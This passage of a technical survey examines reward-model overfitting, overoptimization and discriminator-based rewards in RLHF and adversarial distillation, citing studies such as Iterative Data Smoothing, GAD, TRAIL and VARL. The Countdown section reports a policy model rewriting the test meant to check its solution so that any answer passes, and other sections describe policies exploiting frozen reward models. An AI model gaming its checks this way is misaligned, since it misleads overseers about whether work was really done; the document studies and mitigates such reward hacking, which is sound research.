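Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point, and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The comparisons give the policy no information about other responses, so it can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those compared. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the limit on the gain by 37 percent, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

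The derivation treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones. Still, Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow roughly with $\log M$, because further optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors. A policy trained against a reward model fitted to a small pool should therefore stay closer to its starting point.

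Their smallest run is weak evidence about memorization, however. Its 600 comparisons covered just two prompts and fit into a single batch, so the reward model received one update and trained on each label only once. The experiment also selected among existing responses and did not train a policy. Developers who retrain a reward model on a small recent pool are likely to make several passes over it, which creates a different problem.

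### When repeated passes do harm

Reward models can also overfit large datasets. Ouyang and colleagues found this when responses from the same prompt kept recurring during a single pass. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, studied training over several passes. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to relabel the comparisons in a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The test loss began to rise after one or two passes.

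Their explanation starts from a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among a few options, called arms, without knowing their rewards. Arm 1 is worth 1, and arms 2 and 3 are worth 0. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times but with arm 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, arm 3 wins that single comparison with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. If it does, the comparison adds

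$$-\log \sigma(r_3 - r_1)$$

to the loss. This term keeps falling as the gap between $r_3$ and $r_1$ grows, so it has no finite minimum. With enough training, the reward model scores arm 3 far above arm 1, and a policy that maximizes the score chooses an arm worth nothing. If arm 1 wins, the ranking is right, but the estimated gap still grows without limit when the true gap is only 1.

The example also explains why stopping early helps. After one gradient step from equal scores, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about +462 for arm 1, which has about 731 wins and 269 losses against arm 2, and +1 or −1 for arm 3. The model therefore ranks arm 1 first whichever way the single comparison went. As training continues, the thousand comparisons stop changing the scores once the predicted probability that arm 1 wins reaches the observed frequency of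 about 73 percent. The single comparison has no opposing result to balance it, so it keeps widening the gap between arm 3's score and its opponent's.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels as well as the model. After each pass, it moves every label $y$ part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma\big(r(a) - r(a')\big).$$

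Suppose a label starts at 1, the model gives the preferred response a 55 percent chance after the first pass, and $\beta$ is 0.7, the value used for the neural networks. The new label is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.685$, so the next pass trains the model towards 68.5 percent instead of 100 percent. The model learns common kinds of comparison before their labels have moved far from 1, while the labels for rare kinds move towards one half before the score has changed much.

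With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until training converged. The gold reward also kept rising when policies were trained against a smoothed reward model, while with an ordinary one it began to fall within a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning. Both reward models were taken from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the ordinary one already had the benefit of early stopping. This is some of the best evidence that reward model overfitting contributes to overoptimization, though soft labels can also help training for other reasons.

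Training with this method also has to stop in time. In the mathematical version, the only stationary point has every score difference at zero and every label at one half, so a smoothed reward model would eventually lose what it had learned. Zhu and colleagues found it useful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each pass.

Zhu and colleagues' results with repeated training differ from those of Gao and colleagues, whose reward models did no worse after four passes. Label noise might explain the difference. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, while Zhu and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so some of their labels contradicted the gold reward. Memorizing a wrong label does more damage than memorizing a right one. But no experiment has varied label noise and the number of passes together, and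 the two studies also used different models and amounts of data.

In a small pool of recent samples, almost every kind of comparison is rare. Smoothing would presumably keep the reward model from becoming overconfident, but mostly by keeping its scores close to their starting values. It adds no information about which responses are better.

### Failures during online training

When a reward model fails during reinforcement learning, the cause may be overfitting, or it may be that the policy has drifted since the reward model was trained. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model fitted to an old policy's responses can be inaccurate on a new policy's responses even with unlimited training data.

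In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) describe a failure that they attribute partly to overfitting. They trained a policy and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights. The task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The reward model received 2,000 comparisons of short movement clips over 50 rounds, with simulated labels based on the true reward.

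The researchers then varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training produced a better original policy but a worse new one. In the 8-million-step runs, most clips showed the robot already running well, and few showed the transition from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this caused the reward model to "effectively over-fit to the high-reward region", leaving it unable to guide a policy that could not yet run well.

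This is closer to poor coverage than to overfitting in the usual sense. The reward model might have been perfectly accurate on new clips of good running but unreliable on clips of a robot that keeps falling over. Shuffling or augmenting the same clips would not add the missing examples of bad behaviour. The same problem could also affect recent pools, because a pool that contains only the latest policy's outputs will have very little bad behaviour in it once the policy is good.

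Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues comes closer to the kind of error that small samples cause. The environment was a grid with two rooms, and the policy earned reward for staying in one of them. The training data barely covered the other room, where single reward networks wrongly gave high scores. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, and a few of those earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, each trained on a different resample of the data, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

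Averaging removes errors that differ between networks but not errors they share, so its success suggests that the spurious scores were largely random. However, both experiments use very simple rewards, and in a separate grid world, longer training between rounds did not make new policies noticeably worse.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example of a shared error. Its online RLHF baseline collects new preferences in every round and retrains five reward networks from scratch on all the data so far. The policy's true reward fell after some rounds and recovered after later ones. In one environment, where an agent waters tomatoes, the researchers traced the problem to the comparisons. The path that visited more tomato squares won in many of them, so the reward networks learned to reward every visit, although the true reward counts only the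 first visit to each square. After 1,800 preferences, the policy had learned to stay on a single tomato square. Without this explanation, the changes in true reward could easily be mistaken for the instability of an overfitted model.

More comparisons of the same kind would have supported the same wrong rule, and averaging five networks did not help because all five could learn it. The remedy is a comparison on which the wrong rule and the correct one disagree, such as one between an agent that stays on one square and an agent that visits several. Fresh policy samples can provide such comparisons, because a policy that exploits the error produces examples of it.

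Language models can collapse during online training as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated human choices. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each round of their online method, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the simulator chooses between two of the responses to each prompt. They then update a separate reward model once on these 64 choices before updating the policy. They report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of rounds.

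A reward model that learns from 64 choices at a time looks like an obvious candidate for overfitting, but the solution lay elsewhere. The policy update for a response $y$, compared with another response $y'$, is proportional to

$$\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

plus a penalty for moving too far from a running average of recent policies. Asghari and colleagues added the small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. Suppose that the reward model gives the better response an 80 percent chance of winning. Without the nudge, the update raises the better response with a strength of 0.3 and lowers the worse one with a strength of 0.3. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the strengths become 0.35 and 0.25. This change prevented the collapse. A lower learning rate only delayed it, and both that and going back to an earlier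 checkpoint gave worse results than the nudge.

Since the nudge does not change the reward model's training rule, the collapse probably began in the policy update. A plausible mechanism is that lowering the probability of a bad response must raise the probability of other responses, which may also be bad. Bad rewards could still have contributed, because a gentler policy update would also make the policy less sensitive to them.

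The same work shows that small batches do not necessarily ruin a reward model. Asghari and colleagues' model keeps its weights from round to round and is trained on each batch of choices once, so it never trains to convergence on 64 examples. Their most efficient method also adds 100 small networks on top of the reward model and collects a choice between the two responses for which these networks' predictions differ most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a policy trained with 200,000 choices collected in advance. Selecting pairs this way should be good for ruling out coincidental patterns, since two explanations that fit all the past labels can only be distinguished by a pair that they rank differently.

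### What happens without retraining?

A developer might keep the reward model fixed because retraining it on recent samples could cause overfitting. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* directly tests that choice. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small language model to imitate a larger teacher, here OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's text.

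The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an added layer that outputs a score. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the discriminator learns through the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's response above each of them. Its scores also serve as rewards for the policy. The learning algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight responses from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation.

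Training uses about 200,000 prompts. During a warm-up pass, the policy learns to reproduce the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Two adversarial passes follow, in which both networks update at every step. Each batch has 256 prompts, so the discriminator trains on about 2,000 new policy responses per step, and it trains on each of them only once. The teacher's responses repeat, but only once per pass. The discriminator therefore has little opportunity to memorize its examples, even though all its policy samples are recent.

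For comparison, the researchers gave a policy one pass of ordinary training on the teacher's responses, trained a discriminator on that policy's outputs for two passes, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy was exploiting the frozen discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's responses to the test prompts average 329. With a continually updated discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

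The frozen discriminator had plenty of training data, so a small pool cannot explain its failure. More likely, the policy began to produce responses unlike those the discriminator was trained on, and among these, longer responses scored higher. An updated discriminator would soon have been trained on those long responses as policy samples and would have given them lower scores. BigGAN's generator also collapsed when Brock and colleagues froze its discriminator, although in that case the collapse was immediate.

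The comparison does not show whether occasional updates would have been enough. "Stable" also does not mean that length was never a concern, since the researchers required responses of acceptable length when choosing a checkpoint for evaluation.

An experiment with the warm-up shows how much the results depend on the balance between the two networks. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-4o rated the policy's responses against reference answers that GPT-4o had written. The table shows the ratings on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data and the average on three other test sets.

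| Training | Same source | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without policy warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

A policy that hasn't been warmed up writes so differently from the teacher that the discriminator can easily tell them apart, and the discriminator's scores give the policy little information about how to improve. Without discriminator warm-up, the policy learned nothing useful from the adversarial passes and performed slightly worse than plain imitation. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the rating from 48.9 to 47.8. That might be a sign of overfitting, but a discriminator that is too good at telling the policy from the teacher could have the same effect.

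In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the scores inside GAD runs and found that telling teacher and policy apart is a different skill from ranking the policy's responses. In about 8.5 percent of groups, the eight responses had nearly identical scores, with a spread less than 0.15 times that of all scores at that step. In roughly 15 percent of groups, the spread was less than 0.25 times that of all scores at that step.

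The loss function encourages this, because for a given average score of the policy's responses, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all eight scores are equal. GRPO then magnifies whatever differences remain, so the policy may train on noise as strongly as it would on large differences in score. If half the scores in a group are 1.01 and half are 0.99, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 2 and 0.

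This failure doesn't require memorization. The share of flat groups stayed about the same throughout a 1,500-step run, whereas overfitting would normally get worse with time. When Cui and colleagues added a loss term that spreads out the scores, the share fell below 2 percent.

### Which GAN symptoms have appeared in reward models?

Several symptoms that Karras and colleagues, among others, measured in GANs have counterparts in reward models, but most of these could have another cause. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tracked a GAD discriminator's accuracy on fresh policy responses. It fell below chance six times, compared with once when they mixed in older samples.

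| Symptom in GANs | Evidence in reward models | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Output improves, then gets worse | Observed: gold reward rises, then falls (Gao and colleagues) | Drift, or flaws in the labels |
| Less data gives worse results | Observed (Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues) | Learning too little |
| Held-out performance declines as training continues | Observed over repeated passes (Zhu and colleagues) | Overfitting is the likely cause, but the data were not a recent pool |
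| Accuracy on new samples falls below chance | Observed (Ma and colleagues) | The policy has changed since the last update |
| Feedback comes to depend on a few features | Inferred | The flat scores in GAD come from the loss function |
| Preventing memorization prevents the decline | Partly observed, with smoothed labels (Zhu and colleagues) | Other benefits of soft labels |

The dips below chance look most like the GAN result, in which discriminators classified most unseen real images as fake. But in a GAN, the held-out images come from the same fixed dataset as the training images, so only memorization can explain why the discriminator treats them differently. A policy changes after every update. If it has just learned to produce responses that the discriminator scores highly, its newest responses can outscore the teacher's even when the discriminator has memorized nothing.

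The idea that a reward model will reward the policy for mere novelty is also still an inference. None of these experiments compares the reward model's scores for training responses with its scores for held-out responses from the same version of the policy, as $r_v$ does for real images in a GAN.

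## Do the learned distinctions follow quality or only surface features?

A reward model that scores new samples as accurately as its training samples has not overfit, but it may have learned only to tell long responses from short ones, rather than good from bad. What it learns depends largely on the labels. With preference labels and enough data, a surface feature changes the ideal score only if labelers respond to it. Source labels instead record whether a response came from the policy or from the human or teacher it imitates. With these labels, even a perfect discriminator with unlimited data rewards every difference between the two sets of responses, including surface ones.

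### The ideal score under each kind of label

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the target writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy does. If the discriminator trains on equally many responses from each, a response with score $f$ contributes

$$-p \log \sigma(f) - \pi \log \sigma(-f)$$

to the average loss. The derivative with respect to $f$ is zero when $\sigma(f)/\sigma(-f) = p/\pi$. The left side equals $e^f$, so the best possible score is

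$$f^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Training on pairs leads to almost the same result. GAD shows its discriminator a teacher response and a policy response to the same prompt. The probability that $a$ is the teacher's and $b$ the policy's, and not the other way round, is

$$\frac{p(a)\,\pi(b)}{p(a)\,\pi(b) + p(b)\,\pi(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{\pi(b)}\right).$$

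This is the Bradley–Terry form, so the ideal score is again the log ratio, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant does not affect GRPO, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

The formula does not include quality. Suppose 60 percent of human answers are long but only 30 percent of the policy's are, and the two sources are otherwise identical. A long answer then scores $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ and a short one $\log(0.4/0.7) = -0.56$, so length alone makes a difference of 1.25 points. A factual error that both sources make 10 percent of the time has a ratio of one, so it barely lowers the score. If the policy has become more accurate than the humans and makes the error only 5 percent of the time, the error raises the score by $\log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69$ points.

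As long as the discriminator keeps up with the policy, the advantage of long answers disappears once the policy writes them 60 percent of the time. The policy's average reward under the ideal score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p),$$

which reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy matches the target exactly. The policy would copy the target's flaws along with its strengths, but would not exaggerate either. A frozen discriminator removes this limit. It gives long answers the same 1.25-point advantage however many of them the policy writes, so the policy does best by writing nothing else. This fits the very long responses that appeared when the GAD researchers froze their discriminator.

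More samples correct the errors that coincidences in the sample cause in estimating the formula's ratio. But they only make the discriminator more confident in a systematic surface feature, because that feature is part of the true ratio.

With preference labels, the ideal score is instead $r^*(x,y)$ plus a constant for each prompt, assuming labelers choose between responses according to some underlying reward $r^*$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This score does not depend on $p$ or $\pi$, so a response does not score higher for being rare in the policy's output.

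Length can still affect the score if labelers like long answers for their own sake, in which case length is part of $r^*$, or if length accompanies quality in the labelled pairs. If the longer answer wins 70 percent of the time only because it is usually more accurate, a reward model that cannot detect accuracy will learn to score the longer answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ points higher. A model that can detect accuracy need not learn this bonus if its training data include enough pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one. Better data can therefore correct a misleading correlation in a reward model trained on preference labels, but not a discriminator's reliance on a real difference between its sources.

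### A discriminator that memorized block positions

The clearest demonstration of both problems comes from robotics. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms by adversarial imitation, using 100 demonstrations per task in which people steered the arm. The discriminator compared single frames from these demonstrations with frames from the policy's episodes, and the policy received a reward of $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ was the discriminator's output. The researchers measured success separately, with one point for every step at which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

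In the simplest task, the arm had to lift a red cube. A harder version added two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green. The blocks started in different places in each episode, so the 100 demonstrations contained only 100 arrangements. The ordinary discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorizing all of them and classifying frames with any other arrangement as coming from the policy.

Żołna and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. First, they collected 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified skilled human behaviour as the policy's. Second, they started each of the policy's training episodes with a block arrangement from one of the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use block positions to tell the two apart. The policy then performed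 much better, even though it was still evaluated on random arrangements. Since only the starting positions in training had changed, this is strong evidence that the discriminator's memorization of block positions had been limiting the policy's performance.

The same kinds of check would apply to a discriminator that had memorized a small recent pool of policy samples.

Memorizing the blocks' starting positions is especially harmful because the policy cannot change them. To test how much a policy can learn from a discriminator that memorizes perfectly, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0. The policy still reached about half the score of the best method on the simple task, but it never started to improve on the task with extra blocks.

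It could probably learn on the simple task because the researchers had added the demonstrations to the policy's training data, where their frames had a reward of 1. GRPO has no such fallback because it trains on the policy's own responses, and if they all receive the same score, subtracting the average leaves zero for each one.

### Why irrelevant features matter more as the policy improves

Early in training, a discriminator can identify the policy's samples by their clumsiness. As the policy improves, clumsiness becomes a less useful signal, and the discriminator can only lower its loss further by relying on whatever other differences remain.

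As the policy improves, an irrelevant detail can quickly come to affect a score based on the log density ratio more than task success does. Suppose the cube is in the air in 60 percent of demonstration frames, and an irrelevant visual detail appears in 80 percent of demonstration frames but only 40 percent of the policy's. While the policy lifts the cube in 5 percent of its frames, a lifted cube adds $\log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48$ to the score and the detail adds $\log 2 = 0.69$. Once the policy lifts the cube in 55 percent of its frames, a lifted cube adds only 0.09, while the detail still adds 0.69, almost eight times as much.

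As one remedy, Żołna and colleagues ended the policy's episodes early, once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. The policy's samples then rarely included successful behaviour, so the discriminator could still use success to recognise demonstrations. This helped on easier tasks but failed completely on one that required the arm to insert a block.

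Their main remedy, TRAIL, uses two "constraining sets" of frames, one from the demonstrations and one from the policy's episodes, that differ only in irrelevant features. The researchers used the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has barely moved. A discriminator that can tell whether such a frame comes from a demonstration must be using something other than how skillfully the arm performs the task.

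Let $G$ be the usual discriminator objective, the log-probability of the correct source labels. With $s_E$ and $s_A$ as ordinary frames from the demonstrations and the policy, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ as frames from the constraining sets, the TRAIL discriminator maximizes

$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E, \hat s_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A).$$

Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, the second term trains it to do worse on them. Below one half, the term disappears. The discriminator therefore has to stop using clues that already work in the early frames, such as block positions, without anyone having to list these irrelevant features in advance. It can still use clues that appear only once the arm starts to act.

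With this change, the policy reached expert level on all four main tasks. The discriminator also gave the training demonstrations and the 25 held-out ones similar scores throughout training. Performance varied little with up to about 20 early frames and gradually declined beyond that, presumably because later frames contain some of the behaviour the discriminator should recognize.

### Why regularization was not enough, and augmentation was still necessary

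General regularization limits how complex a discriminator can be, but it does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant features. The discriminator has to locate the red cube to detect whether the arm has lifted it, and a network that can locate the red cube can also locate the blue and green blocks. Stronger regularization may make things worse, because if the irrelevant feature is simpler, a heavily restricted network will keep it and lose the relevant one. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, and found that it helped slightly but still failed when there were extra blocks.

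But TRAIL also depended on augmentation, another general technique. The researchers randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and colour, cropped and rotated it, added noise, and sometimes hid one of the cameras. The table shows the approximate best score during the first 12 hours of training. Both versions of the discriminator used early stopping.

| Task | Constraining sets | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
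|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | No | 165 | 115 |
| Lift the cube | Yes | 155 | 165 |
| Lift the cube, extra blocks | No | 30 | 5 |
| Lift the cube, extra blocks | Yes | 180 | 10 |

With extra blocks, augmentation alone raised the score from 5 to 30 and constraining sets alone raised it from 5 to 10, but together they raised it to 180. This is probably because they block different shortcuts. With only constraining sets, the discriminator could still memorize exact images, including later frames that the sets do not cover. With only augmentation, it could still recognize the arrangement of the blocks in a slightly rotated or darkened image.

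Żołna and colleagues also changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, so that every demonstration frame looked different from every policy frame. The version without constraining sets got worse, even with augmentation that altered brightness and colour, while TRAIL still solved the task.

Language models avoid part of this problem. GAD compares the teacher's and the policy's responses to the same prompts, so a prompt cannot reveal the source of a response the way a block arrangement did. The policy also controls every word of its response and can learn to match the teacher's length or formatting, whereas the robot could not change its gripper's appearance.

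Text has no obvious equivalent of the early frames, because the first words of a response already show its style and may contain the answer. One substitute would be pairs of human and policy responses that labelers consider equally good. A discriminator that can still tell them apart must be using something other than quality. But finding these pairs would require preference labels, which using source labels was meant to avoid.

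### Story length and story summaries

*Right in the Right Way* shows a language-model discriminator relying on a surface feature. In its method, VARL, the reward is the result of an automatic check (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) multiplied by the discriminator's estimate $D$ of the probability that a human wrote the response.

The researchers use $D$ as the reward instead of the log ratio because the log ratio can be negative. A correct answer with $D = 0.2$ would have a log ratio of $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, which is below the zero an incorrect answer receives, so the policy would earn more by failing the check. With $D$, the correct answer receives 0.2. Using $D$ does not change which response the discriminator ranks higher, so differences in style still earn reward.

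In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories for 25,000 prompts from Reddit, and another language model judged whether each story was better than a human's. The researchers compared a discriminator that read the full stories with one that read Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's short descriptions of each story's plot, style, tone and similar properties.

The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training, and fewer of them beat the human ones. When the discriminator read descriptions instead, training was more stable and the judge's reward was higher.

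The density ratio could explain the swings. While the policy's stories are shorter than the human ones, longer stories get more reward, so the policy may overshoot and make them too long. The discriminator then learns to penalize length, and the policy overshoots in the other direction. Memorization is an unlikely cause because the policy trained on each prompt only once, and the human and generated stories did differ in length.

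Hiding length may not be the only reason the descriptions helped. They also discard most of the text, which weakens the discriminator, and a weaker discriminator can stabilize adversarial training even if it doesn't rely on better features. A useful control would be to give the discriminator the stories themselves, cut to a fixed length, which would hide length but keep the other surface details. Descriptions also limit what the policy can learn from the discriminator, because any quality that Gemini leaves out, such as sentence rhythm, cannot affect the reward.

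Still, the full method, VARL, did what its designers wanted. It raised the share of stories that beat a human's from 2 to 22 percent. Training on the judge's reward alone raised the share slightly more, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of human stories. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human distribution. Matching a distribution can therefore be valuable in itself when the alternative is a policy that exaggerates whatever a judge likes.

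### Countdown: a surface difference that revealed cheating

In countdown, another of VARL's tasks, the difference between the sources largely matched the difference between good and bad behaviour. The task is to combine three or four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, returned one file with its solution and another with the test that checks the solution. The policy was told to leave the test unchanged, but it could get full marks by rewriting the test to accept any solution.

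Training on the test result alone led the policy to cheat in this way. The cheating rate stayed above 96 percent even when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With VARL, the rate ended at about 1 percent, and the share of problems the policy really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that a sample came from the policy.

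The discriminator could learn to penalize rewriting the test simply because this kind of cheating was rarer in the demonstrations than in the policy's answers, without any concept of it being wrong. About 10 percent of the demonstrations also contained cheating. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, the ideal discriminator gives a cheating answer $D = 0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$ and an honest one $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$, which discourages cheating. But if only 5 percent of them cheat, a cheating answer gets $0.1/(0.1+0.05) = 0.67$ and an honest one $0.9/(0.9+0.95) = 0.49$, which encourages cheating until the policy's rate matches that of the demonstrations.

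The final rate of 1 percent is lower than distribution matching predicts. Perhaps the policy cheated so rarely after step 30 that the reward had few cheating answers to reinforce. The result could be quite different if half the demonstrations cheated.

VARL's experiment on fixing faulty programs shows the opposite failure, in which the discriminator did not use a real difference in quality. VARL trained one policy on the discriminator's reward alone, without testing its programs. The policy learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its programs were no more likely to work.

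A real discriminator learns easily detected differences first and may never learn the others. The size of an edit is easy to detect, whereas correctness requires working out what the program does. The density ratio describes the reward only when the discriminator can detect every difference. In that case, if all the human fixes work, a broken program has zero probability under the target and its ideal score is infinitely low, so in theory the discriminator should have helped. With both rewards, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent and the edits remained small.

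### Can source labels lead to better responses?

Even so, imitating a better writer can improve quality. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, human raters preferred the GAD policies to the original models and to models simply trained on the teacher's text. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 percent in almost every case. Its policies also shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher than the models trained on the teacher's text did, so the discriminator was rewarding more than copied phrases.

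*GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement on a more social task. The policy read the first part of a real meeting and wrote a continuation, and the discriminator learned to score the real continuation above several of the policy's. Human judges then compared the results with those of other systems. The average win rate was 0.58 for usefulness and 0.55 for human-likeness with ordinary fine-tuning on the real continuations, and it rose to 0.66 and 0.70 with *GLARE*. The gain in human-likeness was almost twice the gain in usefulness, as expected from a reward that compares policy text with human text.

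Huang and colleagues caution that the discriminator's score is not a "policy-independent measure of response quality". The score's formula has the policy's probability in the denominator, so the same response can get a different score as the policy changes. For example, if the policy learns to give clear summaries as often as people do, clear summaries no longer earn reward.

Results on mathematics are much weaker. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students. GAD raised the share of correct answers only from 24.2 to 27.5 percent. With the same training recipe, a judge that gave each response a single score raised it to 62.5 percent, and one that checked responses against a list of criteria raised it to 65.0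 percent. The gap suggests that the policy could have learned more than it did from the discriminator's scores, although GAD might have done better with settings chosen for it.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a teacher assigns higher probabilities to correct solutions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.50 for random scores. This chance was 0.90 when the list of criteria provided the scores, but only 0.35 when the teacher's probabilities did. The teacher tended to assign higher probabilities to incorrect solutions, perhaps because some were fluent but flawed while some correct ones used an unfamiliar style. This tests only the numerator of the density ratio, but it shows that text a good teacher would probably write is not necessarily correct.

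### Adding information about quality

If source labels mostly teach style, one solution is to put the policy's text in both classes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this for step-by-step reasoning. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors. For school mathematics problems, these errors include flipped plus and minus signs, slightly changed numbers, and final answers swapped with intermediate results.

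A corrupted expert solution still reads like the expert's, so style no longer separates the classes. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18 when the labels did not use the final answer. It rose to 0.47 when the labels were based on agreement with the expert's answer, and to 0.54 when corrupted solutions were also added. The reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in this last version. Answer-based labels raised the share of problems that the trained policy solved from 31 percent to 56 percent, and the corrupted solutions added little.

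The reward in the first version had some relation to correctness, but most of the improvement came from information about correctness. Comparing final answers is a simple form of grading that requires a question with one recognizable answer, so it would not work for stories or advice.

Fanconi and colleagues also changed a single number or operator in otherwise correct solutions and checked where the reward fell most. With a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop came within one token of the error in 65.8 percent of cases, about 54 percentage points above chance. This is good evidence that a reward can respond to a change in reasoning when the style stays the same. But the reward model had seen the same kinds of error in training, so it might be less sensitive to a misunderstanding of the question or an unjustified assumption.

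*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that pretrains a reward model to tell policies apart by their writing and then adds human judgements. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response. During pretraining, it learns to give a higher score when the same policy wrote both responses. The larger of the two POLAR models was pretrained on 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 language models and training checkpoints. With that much data, coincidences in particular samples should matter very little.

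The motivation is again a density ratio. If a policy maximizes a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Every reward can therefore be written as a comparison between two policies, even one learned from preference labels. But the equation does not mean that telling policies apart is the same as judging quality. With preference labels, the labelers' judgements determine $\pi^*$. With source labels, $\pi^*$ is whichever policy supplied the target responses.

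POLAR's results show the difference between learning quality and learning surface features. A 1.8-billion-parameter version received the best of several responses as a reference and had to choose the better of two others. After pretraining alone, its choices agreed with the benchmark's ranking 66.3 percent of the time. Choosing whichever response was more similar to the reference, as measured by an OpenAI text-embedding model, achieved 65.5 percent. Fine-tuning on about 150,000 human rankings raised POLAR's score to 74.0 percent.

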